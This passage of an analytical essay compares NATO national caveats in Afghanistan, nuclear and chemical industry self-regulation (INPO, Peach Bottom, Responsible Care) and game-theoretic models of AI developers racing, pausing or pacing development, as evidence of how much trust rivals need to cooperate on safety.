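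The entry on night operations is the least certain because it rests on an Institute for the Study of War account from about 2009 and the account of a Canadian member of parliament who visited Afghanistan. Neither establishes whether Germany had a written rule or its officers had become cautious. Saideman and Auerswald heard of many "soft caveats", which units imposed on themselves because they feared a row at home. Other restrictions were deliberate but unwritten, and commanders learned of them only when they made a request. Allies also pledged aircraft flying hours "subject to availability", and alliance sources complained in Reuters' *Restrictions on NATO troops in Afghanistan* (2006) that the aircraft were too often unavailable.

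Nobody outside the alliance has a reliable count of caveats over the whole war. In 2006 General James Jones, then the Supreme Allied Commander, spoke of about 50, but Reuters reported that these were only the main ones he wanted to remove and that officials put the total at "scores". Saideman and Auerswald give a range of 50 to 80, drawing on Jones and on a 2008 interview with another senior NATO general. According to a figure quoted by the Institute for the Study of War, nearly half of ISAF's forces had some form of caveat by about 2009.

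These figures measure different things, so they can't show whether the total rose or fell. *Fighting against allies* (2014), a Massey University thesis on the subject, points to governments' sensitivity and the secrecy of the rules. Sources disagree even about which countries were unrestricted. The Atlantic Council listed only the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands as unrestricted, whereas Saideman and Auerswald rate Danish caveats as loose and Dutch ones as medium.

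### Coalitions, presidents and generals

Saideman and Auerswald studied why some governments restricted what their soldiers could do and others did not. They compared the sixteen countries with at least 500 troops in ISAF in 2009 and rated these restrictions, known as caveats, mainly on whether troops could go to the dangerous south and east and whether they could attack. They conducted about 85 interviews with officers and officials for the article, and the book drew on more than 250 in total.

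Auerswald and Saideman used principal-agent theory to list the tools a government can use to control its troops, but the theory could not explain why governments used them so differently, so they turned to domestic politics. In a coalition government, the party least keen on the war can demand conditions in return for its consent, and these become caveats on what the troops may do. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can decide freely or leave the matter to a general. The result then depends on whether the person deciding cares more about what the troops achieve or about how they behave.

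The table shows the ratings as they stood in 2009. It differs from the 2012 article only on Turkey, which the article listed among the coalition governments. A single party had governed Turkey since 2002, and the book classifies it that way.

| Who decided | Tight caveats | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition governments | Belgium, Germany, Italy | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark |
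| Presidents and governments of one party | Romania, Spain, Turkey | Australia | Canada, France, Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

Six of the seven coalitions had medium or tight caveats, compared with four of the nine other governments. This fits the theory, but only weakly, because a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight if government type made no difference. Canada also fits poorly, since it had a minority government from 2004, which should have behaved like a coalition, yet its caveats were loose. Saideman and Auerswald attribute this to the opposition parties' inability to combine, which may well be right, but they arrived at that explanation after the fact.

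Changes within single countries are better evidence. Canadian soldiers beat a Somali prisoner to death in 1993, and the scandal left General Ray Henault, who ran the Canadian forces until 2005, determined to control how his troops behaved. Hillier replaced him and introduced what he called a philosophy centred on mission command. David Fraser, who led the Canadians in Kandahar in 2006, described his dealings with headquarters as "notification, not approval". In France, Jacques Chirac had kept the main force in Kabul, but Nicolas Sarkozy moved troops to the more dangerous east after becoming president in 2007. German caveats changed much less, even though the governing coalition changed, because parliament had to approve every mandate, and mandates came up for renewal each year.

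Rival explanations, such as exposure to terrorism and public opinion, account for the caveats less well. Terrorists linked to al-Qaeda killed 191 people in Madrid in 2004, yet Spain kept tight caveats, while Poland had suffered no such attack and kept loose ones. Average public support for the mission between 2006 and 2008 was almost as low in Poland, at 21 per cent, as in Turkey, at 18 per cent, yet Turkey's caveats were tight.

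Hillier's reform also shows that mission command could work in Afghanistan. It worked within the Canadian chain of command, where the commander who gave officers freedom to act could also choose and remove them.

### The riot at Meymana

In 2006 a crowd attacked a Norwegian reconstruction team in Meymana, in the north-west. The Norwegians were outgunned and called for help. The ISAF command had other troops nearby, mostly Germans, but their caveats kept them inside their own area. The British, who were busy moving into the southern province of Helmand, sent a relief force. A senior American general told the researchers that it was "a near thing."

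German officials later said that NATO had never asked them to rescue anybody, and that their defence minister could have agreed if it had. Officers from allied countries disputed this. But even by the German account, help for the Norwegians under attack depended on a minister's permission. After a mass prison escape in the summer of 2008, a French mentoring team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late because the French needed permission from Paris. Several Canadian officers said the delay significantly affected an important operation.

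Roger Housen, a Belgian colonel, served the alliance's intent by disobeying his own government. His job at ISAF headquarters in 2003 and 2004 included collecting heavy weapons in the Panjshir Valley, but Belgium did not let him take his soldiers there, and no other country would provide an escort. When the defence minister refused to make an exception, Housen took them anyway. He could do so because Belgium had no system for checking on him, and he reckoned that the government would find out only if somebody died.

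### The price of taking part

Auerswald and Saideman themselves defend caveats up to a point. NATO decides by consensus and asks members to volunteer troops. If joining a mission meant handing over soldiers without conditions, reluctant governments would vote against it or send no one. The political risk at home was real, as the Dutch government showed when it fell in 2010 over whether to remain in Afghanistan. A red card can also prevent a blunder. In Kosovo in 1999, the British general Mike Jackson refused an order from the Supreme Allied Commander to block an airport's runways against Russian forces, saying that he would not start a third world war.

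NATO's planners wrote the original plan for Afghanistan broadly enough that nations could opt in or out of particular missions. Sean Maloney, a historian who was in Kabul in 2004, called caveats, the national restrictions on what troops could do, "a huge problem" in testimony published by openparliament.ca. But he also thought they were legitimate and that the commander had to use his resources within them.

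Commanders could not plan around every caveat, because governments did not declare them all. Working around a caveat also meant sending other troops who were free to go, and those troops suffered heavier losses. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers in action from a contingent of about 2,800, and Germany 29 from one of about 4,200. The sense that Canada was alone in Kandahar made it harder for the Canadian government to keep fighting there. General John Craddock, another Supreme Allied Commander, would reportedly have accepted fewer troops if the allies had dropped their caveats.

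Defenders of caveats are right that many governments would not have sent soldiers without keeping some control over them. But Canada and France loosened their caveats and stayed, so their participation did not depend on those particular restrictions.

### Incentives failed first

Two of the four conditions, shared doctrine and common training, were largely met. The allies disagreed about the finer points of mission command, but the Germans near Meymana stayed put for reasons other than differences in doctrine or a lack of training with Norwegians.

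Mutual trust was only partial. Allies could plan around written caveats, since a contingent that kept to them was doing what its government had said it would do. Unwritten caveats did more damage because allies discovered them when they needed help. Resentment grew, and some officers began calling the more restricted contingents "rations-consumers".

The allies did not meet the condition of aligned incentives. All of them would benefit from a stable Afghanistan, but each government answered to its own voters for its soldiers' deaths, and each officer's career depended on his own government. The NATO treaty did little to change this. Australia and New Zealand, which are not members, controlled their contingents much as Britain and Canada did, except that they used their status as outsiders to avoid some of the harder tasks. When a government's incentives changed, its behaviour changed too.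 Sarkozy wanted more influence in NATO and concluded that France would have to take more risk in Afghanistan to get it.

Most allies might have accepted more common command against a threat to their survival than they did in Afghanistan. But such a threat can also lead a state to keep control of its own troops. In early 1942, with Japan advancing, Winston Churchill tried to send two Australian divisions to the Dutch East Indies, and the Australian prime minister, John Curtin, insisted that they come home to defend Australia.

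Governments with no alliance can copy the parts of NATO that worked. They can agree on definitions and hold exercises without trusting each other much, and both would help when their interests coincide. They should still expect every government to keep the right to veto tasks for its own forces. An agreement between them would therefore work better if it required each government to declare its exceptions in advance and avoided any task that fails if one party must first ask its capital for permission. Rivals also have a reason, which allies mostly lack, to hide their exceptions, because the other side can exploit a declared restriction.

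## Nuclear operators and chemical firms: companies that policed themselves

Unlike the allies in Afghanistan, who had a common doctrine before they went to war, American nuclear and chemical companies had to build theirs after disasters had made the public distrust them. Companies in both industries agreed to a common standard and promised to hold each other to it. The nuclear utilities did considerably better, for reasons that bear on whether AI developers could copy them.

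### Inspectors from other utilities

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the accident changed the industry. Officials recalled that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards they saw that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin all the others. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict federal rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

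In 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected all 66 American nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and a week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. A third of the team worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Most of them therefore knew from their own work how a plant should run, and they took new ideas back to their utilities.

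INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

INPO also evaluated and accredited each utility's training programmes every two years, and its inspectors watched operators handle simulator exercises. This met much of the condition of common training, although operators from different utilities still trained separately. INPO discouraged box-ticking. A plant with problems wrote its own plan for fixing them, and INPO checked its progress and arranged help from other plants. This approach came fairly close to mission command.

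Insurance costs reinforced the peer pressure. The utilities insure one another against losses at their own sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance, and none had ever left. The premium supplies only part of the price that Hayek's man on the spot would need. It reflects damaged equipment, decontamination and interruptions to the power supply, while a federal law limits what an operator has to pay if an accident harms the public.

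The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backed up the industry's self-policing with its own plant inspections. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The episode became the industry's main proof that INPO had power, and the oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the order. INPO has a smaller role in the chronology that its president, Zack Pate, set out in a letter to the utility's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the utility's behalf.

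INPO found clear evidence of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5, a grade that the oil spill commission describes as triggering a shutdown. Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a small team to check on progress and visited him privately in Philadelphia. In June 1986 the NRC's staff also criticized the company's management in a formal assessment. INPO inspected the plant again in October and raised the grade to 4, and in November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive. Despite the 5 and more than two years of warnings, nobody closed the plant.

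The decisive evidence came from six engineers whom the company hired from General Electric late in 1986 and assigned to control room shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the operators' conduct, without result, and then went to the NRC. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the NRC's commissioners that the order came after investigators had validated the information. Witnesses later told the company's own inquiry that essentially all the control room operators had been inattentive or asleep at some time in the preceding months. They also described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

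INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At the request of the company's chief executive, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery, but the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO inspected Peach Bottom again in September and rated it 5 again. When the inspectors presented their findings on the plant and head office, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the chief operating officer let INPO see the records of the company's inquiry only after a long argument with Pate.

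In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management. He wanted every board member to have a copy, and he asked the company to send others to its insurer, the utilities that owned shares in the plant and the head of the NRC. In a covering letter of 29 January, Austin accepted management's responsibility for the failures but said Pate had raised no new substantive issues. Five days later Austin resigned as the company's president, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Several other senior executives lost their jobs.

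Peach Bottom had expert inspectors, private grades and an insurer that paid attention to those grades. None of these swayed managers who treated criticism as an attack. The plant closed because people who worked beside the operators reported them to an agency that could order it shut, and the leadership changed after INPO went over the executives' heads. The engineers were in much the same position as an evaluator embedded at an AI company, and their warnings achieved nothing until they reached someone with the power to act.

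### Who made the plants safer?

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that James Ellis, who headed INPO in 2010, gave the oil spill commission. A typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its potential annual output in the 1980s and around 91 per cent by 2010. By then, automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six.

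It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. All the utilities belonged to it, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also changed at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses the extra regulation and tougher enforcement that followed the accident, and *Uranium Triangle* (2022) attributes safer plants to the end of the friendly regulatory and political treatment the industry had received after 1954. Utilities also earn more when their reactors run without interruption, so they would have wanted some of these improvements anyway. The figures mostly measure reliability, because serious accidents are too rare to show a trend.

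Rees regards INPO as highly successful, but he does not claim that it worked alone, and he called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His interviews are good evidence of how the utilities came to pressure each other, but they cannot show how much credit belongs to INPO and how much to the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both of inspecting some plants too gently, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO was good at finding problems but depended on others when a company refused to fix them.

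### Responsible Care and the chemical companies

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following year Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people who did not live near a chemical plant made no distinction between companies.

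*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, describes the programme's first decade. The programme was a form of management-based regulation, but no regulator oversaw it. Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than a hundred management practices. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide how much. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel members, but it never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements, and a member of its board spoke of a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

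King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports that American manufacturers must file with the federal Environmental Protection Agency on their plants' emissions of listed toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Most members were large, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

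King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because total pounds would be misleading when some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. Each chemical's weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds whose accidental release requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for a fairly benign one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the first counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with more weight for larger plants, and its improvement was the fall in this score from one year to the next.

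Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as King and Lenox expected, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But so were companies that polluted more than others in the same business. And between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox hesitated to say that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it had not speeded it up. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after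 1990 than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

King and Lenox argue that the programme worked as a smoke screen. A company could adopt the codes on paper, share the respectability of better firms and do little to carry them out, because outsiders could not easily tell the difference. The members were also protecting the industry's reputation, which they could improve by persuading people as well as by polluting less.

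Later research has not settled whether self-regulation reduces pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) place that study and King and Lenox's among those that found such programmes counter-productive, but they also cite researchers who found that voluntary programmes can reduce pollution. Self-regulation may work better for preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, were the first to test the programme's effect on accidents, and later researchers count their study among those in which self-regulation helped. If self-regulation reduced accidents but not pollution, the likely reason is that an explosion damages the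 company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

### Outside certification

The association eventually stopped relying on its members' word. By October 2002, when the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on the research, the industry could reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, every participant in Responsible Care had to be certified by an independent third party. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits his work with Lenox with directly helping to improve the programme. He concludes that effective programmes have impartial checks and an outside party,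 such as a regulator or campaign group, that can discipline members.

Certification replaced self-assessment with an outside check, which made it harder for companies to adopt the programme only on paper. But a certificate shows only that a company has the required procedures, so regulators still have to measure its emissions and accidents separately. A company that does badly in the check faces no penalty unless the association, a customer or a regulator is prepared to act on the result.

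### Sanctions, access and competition

The two industries differed in several ways at once.

| | Nuclear utilities under INPO | Chemical companies before outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Shared downside | One bad accident could turn the public and the government against every plant | One bad accident damaged every company's reputation |
| Direct competition | Little | Often considerable |
| Sanctions | Dearer insurance, pressure on executives, and a regulator that could close a plant | Expulsion in theory |
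| Access to plants | Peer teams on site for two weeks every two years | None required by the programme |

Comparing two industries cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Both faced a shared downside, so that alone was not enough to make self-regulation work. The downside was probably greater for the utilities, because nuclear power stopped expanding for three decades after Three Mile Island. A utility outside INPO would also have had trouble getting insurance, whereas a chemical company could stay out of Responsible Care and still enjoy many of the benefits of the trade association's work. Jennifer Nash points out that such programmes generally have this weakness.

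The Peach Bottom case helps separate the effect of access from that of sanctions. INPO had access to the plant from the start, and the utilities had little reason to undercut each other, yet the company changed course only when outsiders forced it to. Offshore drilling offers similar evidence. The oil spill commission found that between 2004 and 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation, and noted that British regulators had long required operators to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. Conditions at sea also differ, but a company's own culture cannot explain why its safety record varies with the government regulating it.

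Who runs the scheme also matters. INPO cannot lobby for nuclear power, whereas the Chemical Manufacturers Association began as a defence against harmful regulation. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that those standards had fallen to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet.

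### Monopolies and rivals

Frontier developers have some of INPO's advantages. There are few of them, one company's catastrophe could bring regulation or public anger on all of them, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology best. Like INPO, an equivalent body for AI could pay its staff as well as the companies do, and so avoid the shortage of experts that government inspectors face.

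AI developers differ from nuclear utilities mainly in what they could take from each other. When INPO began, most American utilities were regional monopolies, and regulation limited economic competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers could not move to the utility that had sent the inspectors. AI developers sell to the same customers, so a company that delays a model because a peer inspector found a fault may lose business to that inspector's employer. The inspector would also see unreleased models and training methods that his own company would like to have. INPO removes the plant's name when it shares a lesson with other utilities, but there are so few frontier developers that everyone could guess which one had the problem.

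The oil companies raised a milder form of this objection. Rex Tillerson, then the head of ExxonMobil, told the oil spill commission that "Safety is not proprietary" and that his company shared its best practices. But he doubted that all of INPO's methods would suit an industry with so many changing technologies and locations. The government's chief offshore regulator warned that companies might not let rivals' inspectors see confidential designs. The commission still recommended that the industry set up a safety institute, separate from the industry's lobbyists, that would use experts on loan and protect company secrets.

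Banking shows the risk of trusting competitors to police themselves voluntarily. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged their mortgage investments. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

An AI version of INPO would therefore have to depend less on goodwill between its members. It could replace most inspectors on loan with permanent ones who would not return to a competitor, though it would lose some current expertise. Accredited safety training would reveal few secrets. The inspectors would also need a duty to report serious faults to a regulator that could order a company to stop, because executives of rival companies have less reason than utility executives did to help the worst performer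 improve.

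## How much trust rivals need to stop racing: the formal models

The utilities in INPO could safely help each other because none of them could take another's customers. Researchers have built mathematical models of the opposite case, in which a developer that takes more care falls behind. These models leave out most of what happens inside a company, but they give a rough estimate of how much one rival must trust another before it makes sense to stop racing, and they identify cases in which no amount of trust is enough.

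### A race with a single move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

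A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

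s = μ/(en)

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with μ, because skimping on safety helps a team less when capability varies more. Once μ reaches en, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, where abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability by half the full range.

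| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. Teams that know none of the capabilities cannot react this way.

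However, extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. When μ and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own.

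The finding about information is a poor argument for secrecy about safety. It concerns knowledge of the teams' capabilities, whereas a developer deciding whether to hold back wants to know what its rivals are doing. Each team in the model also chooses only once, so none can reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and they suggest reducing enmity through common aims and joint projects.

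### Five factors for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the race as a collective action problem. Companies would all be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. By cooperation, they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so a company can cooperate and still compete in everything else.

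They name five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. A simple comparison shows how these work together. Suppose a company believes with probability p that its rival will take care. Taking care is then the better choice if

p × (payoff when both are careful − payoff from exploiting a careful rival) > (1 − p) × (payoff when both are careless − payoff from being the only careful one)

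| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the comparison | Condition it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies expect each other to take care | Raises p | Mutual trust |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all take care | Raises the payoff when both are careful | Aligned incentives |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if its rival does not return its care | Raises the payoff from being the only careful one | Aligned incentives |
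| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting a careful rival | Lowers the payoff from exploiting | Aligned incentives |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody takes care | Lowers the payoff when both are careless | Aligned incentives |

Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 8 if it exploits a careful rival, 4 if both are careless and 2 if it alone is careful. The company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the payoff from exploiting a careful rival rises from 8 to 12, the company should cut corners even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. Trust can therefore change the company's choice only if the payoff from mutual care is higher than the payoff from exploiting a careful rival.

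Shared doctrine and common training could both raise trust, though neither corresponds directly to any of the five factors. OpenAI, where all three authors then worked, suggested in a summary that companies could build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to a high standard and working together on safety benchmarks. Agreeing on benchmarks would be a first step towards a shared doctrine.

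Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on an advantage to being first, which AI may not offer, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a good deal from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. AI companies face weaker versions of these pressures. If progress is very fast, they may also have only one real chance to cooperate, which would give them little reason to build a reputation for cooperating.

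### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down. Amodei also warned that something could go wrong if everyone races too fast to put guardrails in place, according to the Forum's transcript of a panel with both men.

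In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin from the remarks about a pause and ask why coordination should be so hard. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own level of technology and fall with its rival's. Development also carries a hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. A hazard of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. The hazard depends on the leading firm's level of technology and disappears once both firms have stopped, because the danger comes from developing the technology further, not from using it.

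Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has just stopped at the same level compares the hazard with the rate at which its own profits would grow if it continued alone. Early in the race, this growth rate is higher than the hazard, so the firm continues. At some level the hazard matches the growth rate, and from then on a firm would rather stop even if its rival already has. If both firms are still going when they reach this threshold, either can stop knowing that the other will see it and also want to stop. In every equilibrium, development therefore ends at or before this threshold, without the firms having to make an agreement or keep a promise.

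The threshold at which rivals stop can still be dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for market share. With the parameters used, firms that always split the market equally stop when the hazard is 0.3. If a lead wins market share, the threshold is more than three times as high, and the hazard there is 0.8. In that case, both firms would do better to stop earlier together, since much of what each gains from its last advances comes at the other's expense.

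The result also depends on transparency, meaning how quickly and accurately a firm can observe a rival's actions, such as a pause. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay is too long, a firm never gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it hears the news. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

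They work this out for a technology that is already past the threshold, so that both firms would like to stop together immediately. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, λ the hazard and r the rate at which firms discount the future. The longest average delay at which stopping first can still pay is

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

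For α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, this comes to 15 years, if time is measured in years. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot a little. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. Slow detection therefore does limited harm if each firm is sure that the other is rational, at least when the technology is this dangerous.

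### Why faster detection can backfire

Doubt about the rival does more damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. They define trust as the belief that the rival is rational. This is narrower than the mutual trust of mission command, because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping their word. A firm only has to believe that when its rival learns the firm has stopped, the rival will see that stopping is in its own interest too.

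They find three zones of trust:

- With low trust, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop immediately, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to race forever.
- With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

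Firms can stop in two ways, and transparency affects them differently. If they stop together at an agreed moment, each has to stop before it knows whether the other has. Each is therefore tempted to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When news travels slowly, waiting for proof is less attractive because the firm has to live with the danger for longer. Faster news shortens the wait, and once news travels fast enough, both firms prefer to wait and neither stops.

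The other way is for one firm to stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster detection helps here, because a rational rival learns of the stop sooner and the first firm loses less ground. If detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and early stopping is possible again. At some intermediate speeds, detection can be fast enough to make waiting attractive but too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

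The table shows how much trust each way of stopping requires, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with the same parameters as before. The last column assumes odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, which is a probability of about 8 per cent.

| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at trust of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
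| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | Both may stop at once, or race forever |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Neither ever stops |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

At this level of trust, early stopping is impossible when the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years. Shorter delays make it possible, but only weakly at first. With a delay of six months, the probability that two rational firms will race forever could still be as high as 90 per cent under the formula.

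These levels of trust look low because a hazard of 1 means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year, which makes almost any gamble on stopping better than continuing to race. The parameters also break one of the paper's conditions, that r should be greater than α − β, though the formulas still give finite values. A milder case that meets the condition has a hazard of 0.2, α = 0.15, β = 0.10 and r = 0.1. Stopping first then requires trust of 20 per cent even if news arrives instantly, and 24 per cent if it takes six months. With trust of 50 per cent and the same six-month delay, two rational firms would race forever at most one time in ten. For given rates of profit, stopping requires more trust when the technology is less dangerous.

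Faster detection can also backfire in the milder case, but only at delays of between about four and five and a half years when trust is 50 per cent. With either set of numbers, firms that trust each other enough to stop together at some speed of detection also trust each other enough for stopping first to be worthwhile once the delay is below about four months. The result is a reason for caution about small improvements to very slow monitoring, but it gives developers little excuse to refuse inspections that would reveal a pause within weeks.

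### Slowing down instead of stopping

Firms can usually restart a project, but the model of stopping assumes they cannot. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption and ask when profit-seeking firms would pace their development without government intervention. They wrote the paper in September, after Amodei had called on the industry to do so.

Each of the two firms can now develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face the hazard until the threshold catches up, even if they have paused. Firms "race" when they develop at full speed and "pace" when they advance along the threshold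 at speed g.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Relative to current profits, two firms that start level on the threshold can expect

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) each, if both pace forever
- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) each, if both race forever

Pacing is at least as good for both when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. With α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and g = 0.5, it is 0.05 a year. If the hazard is higher than that, both firms are better off pacing.

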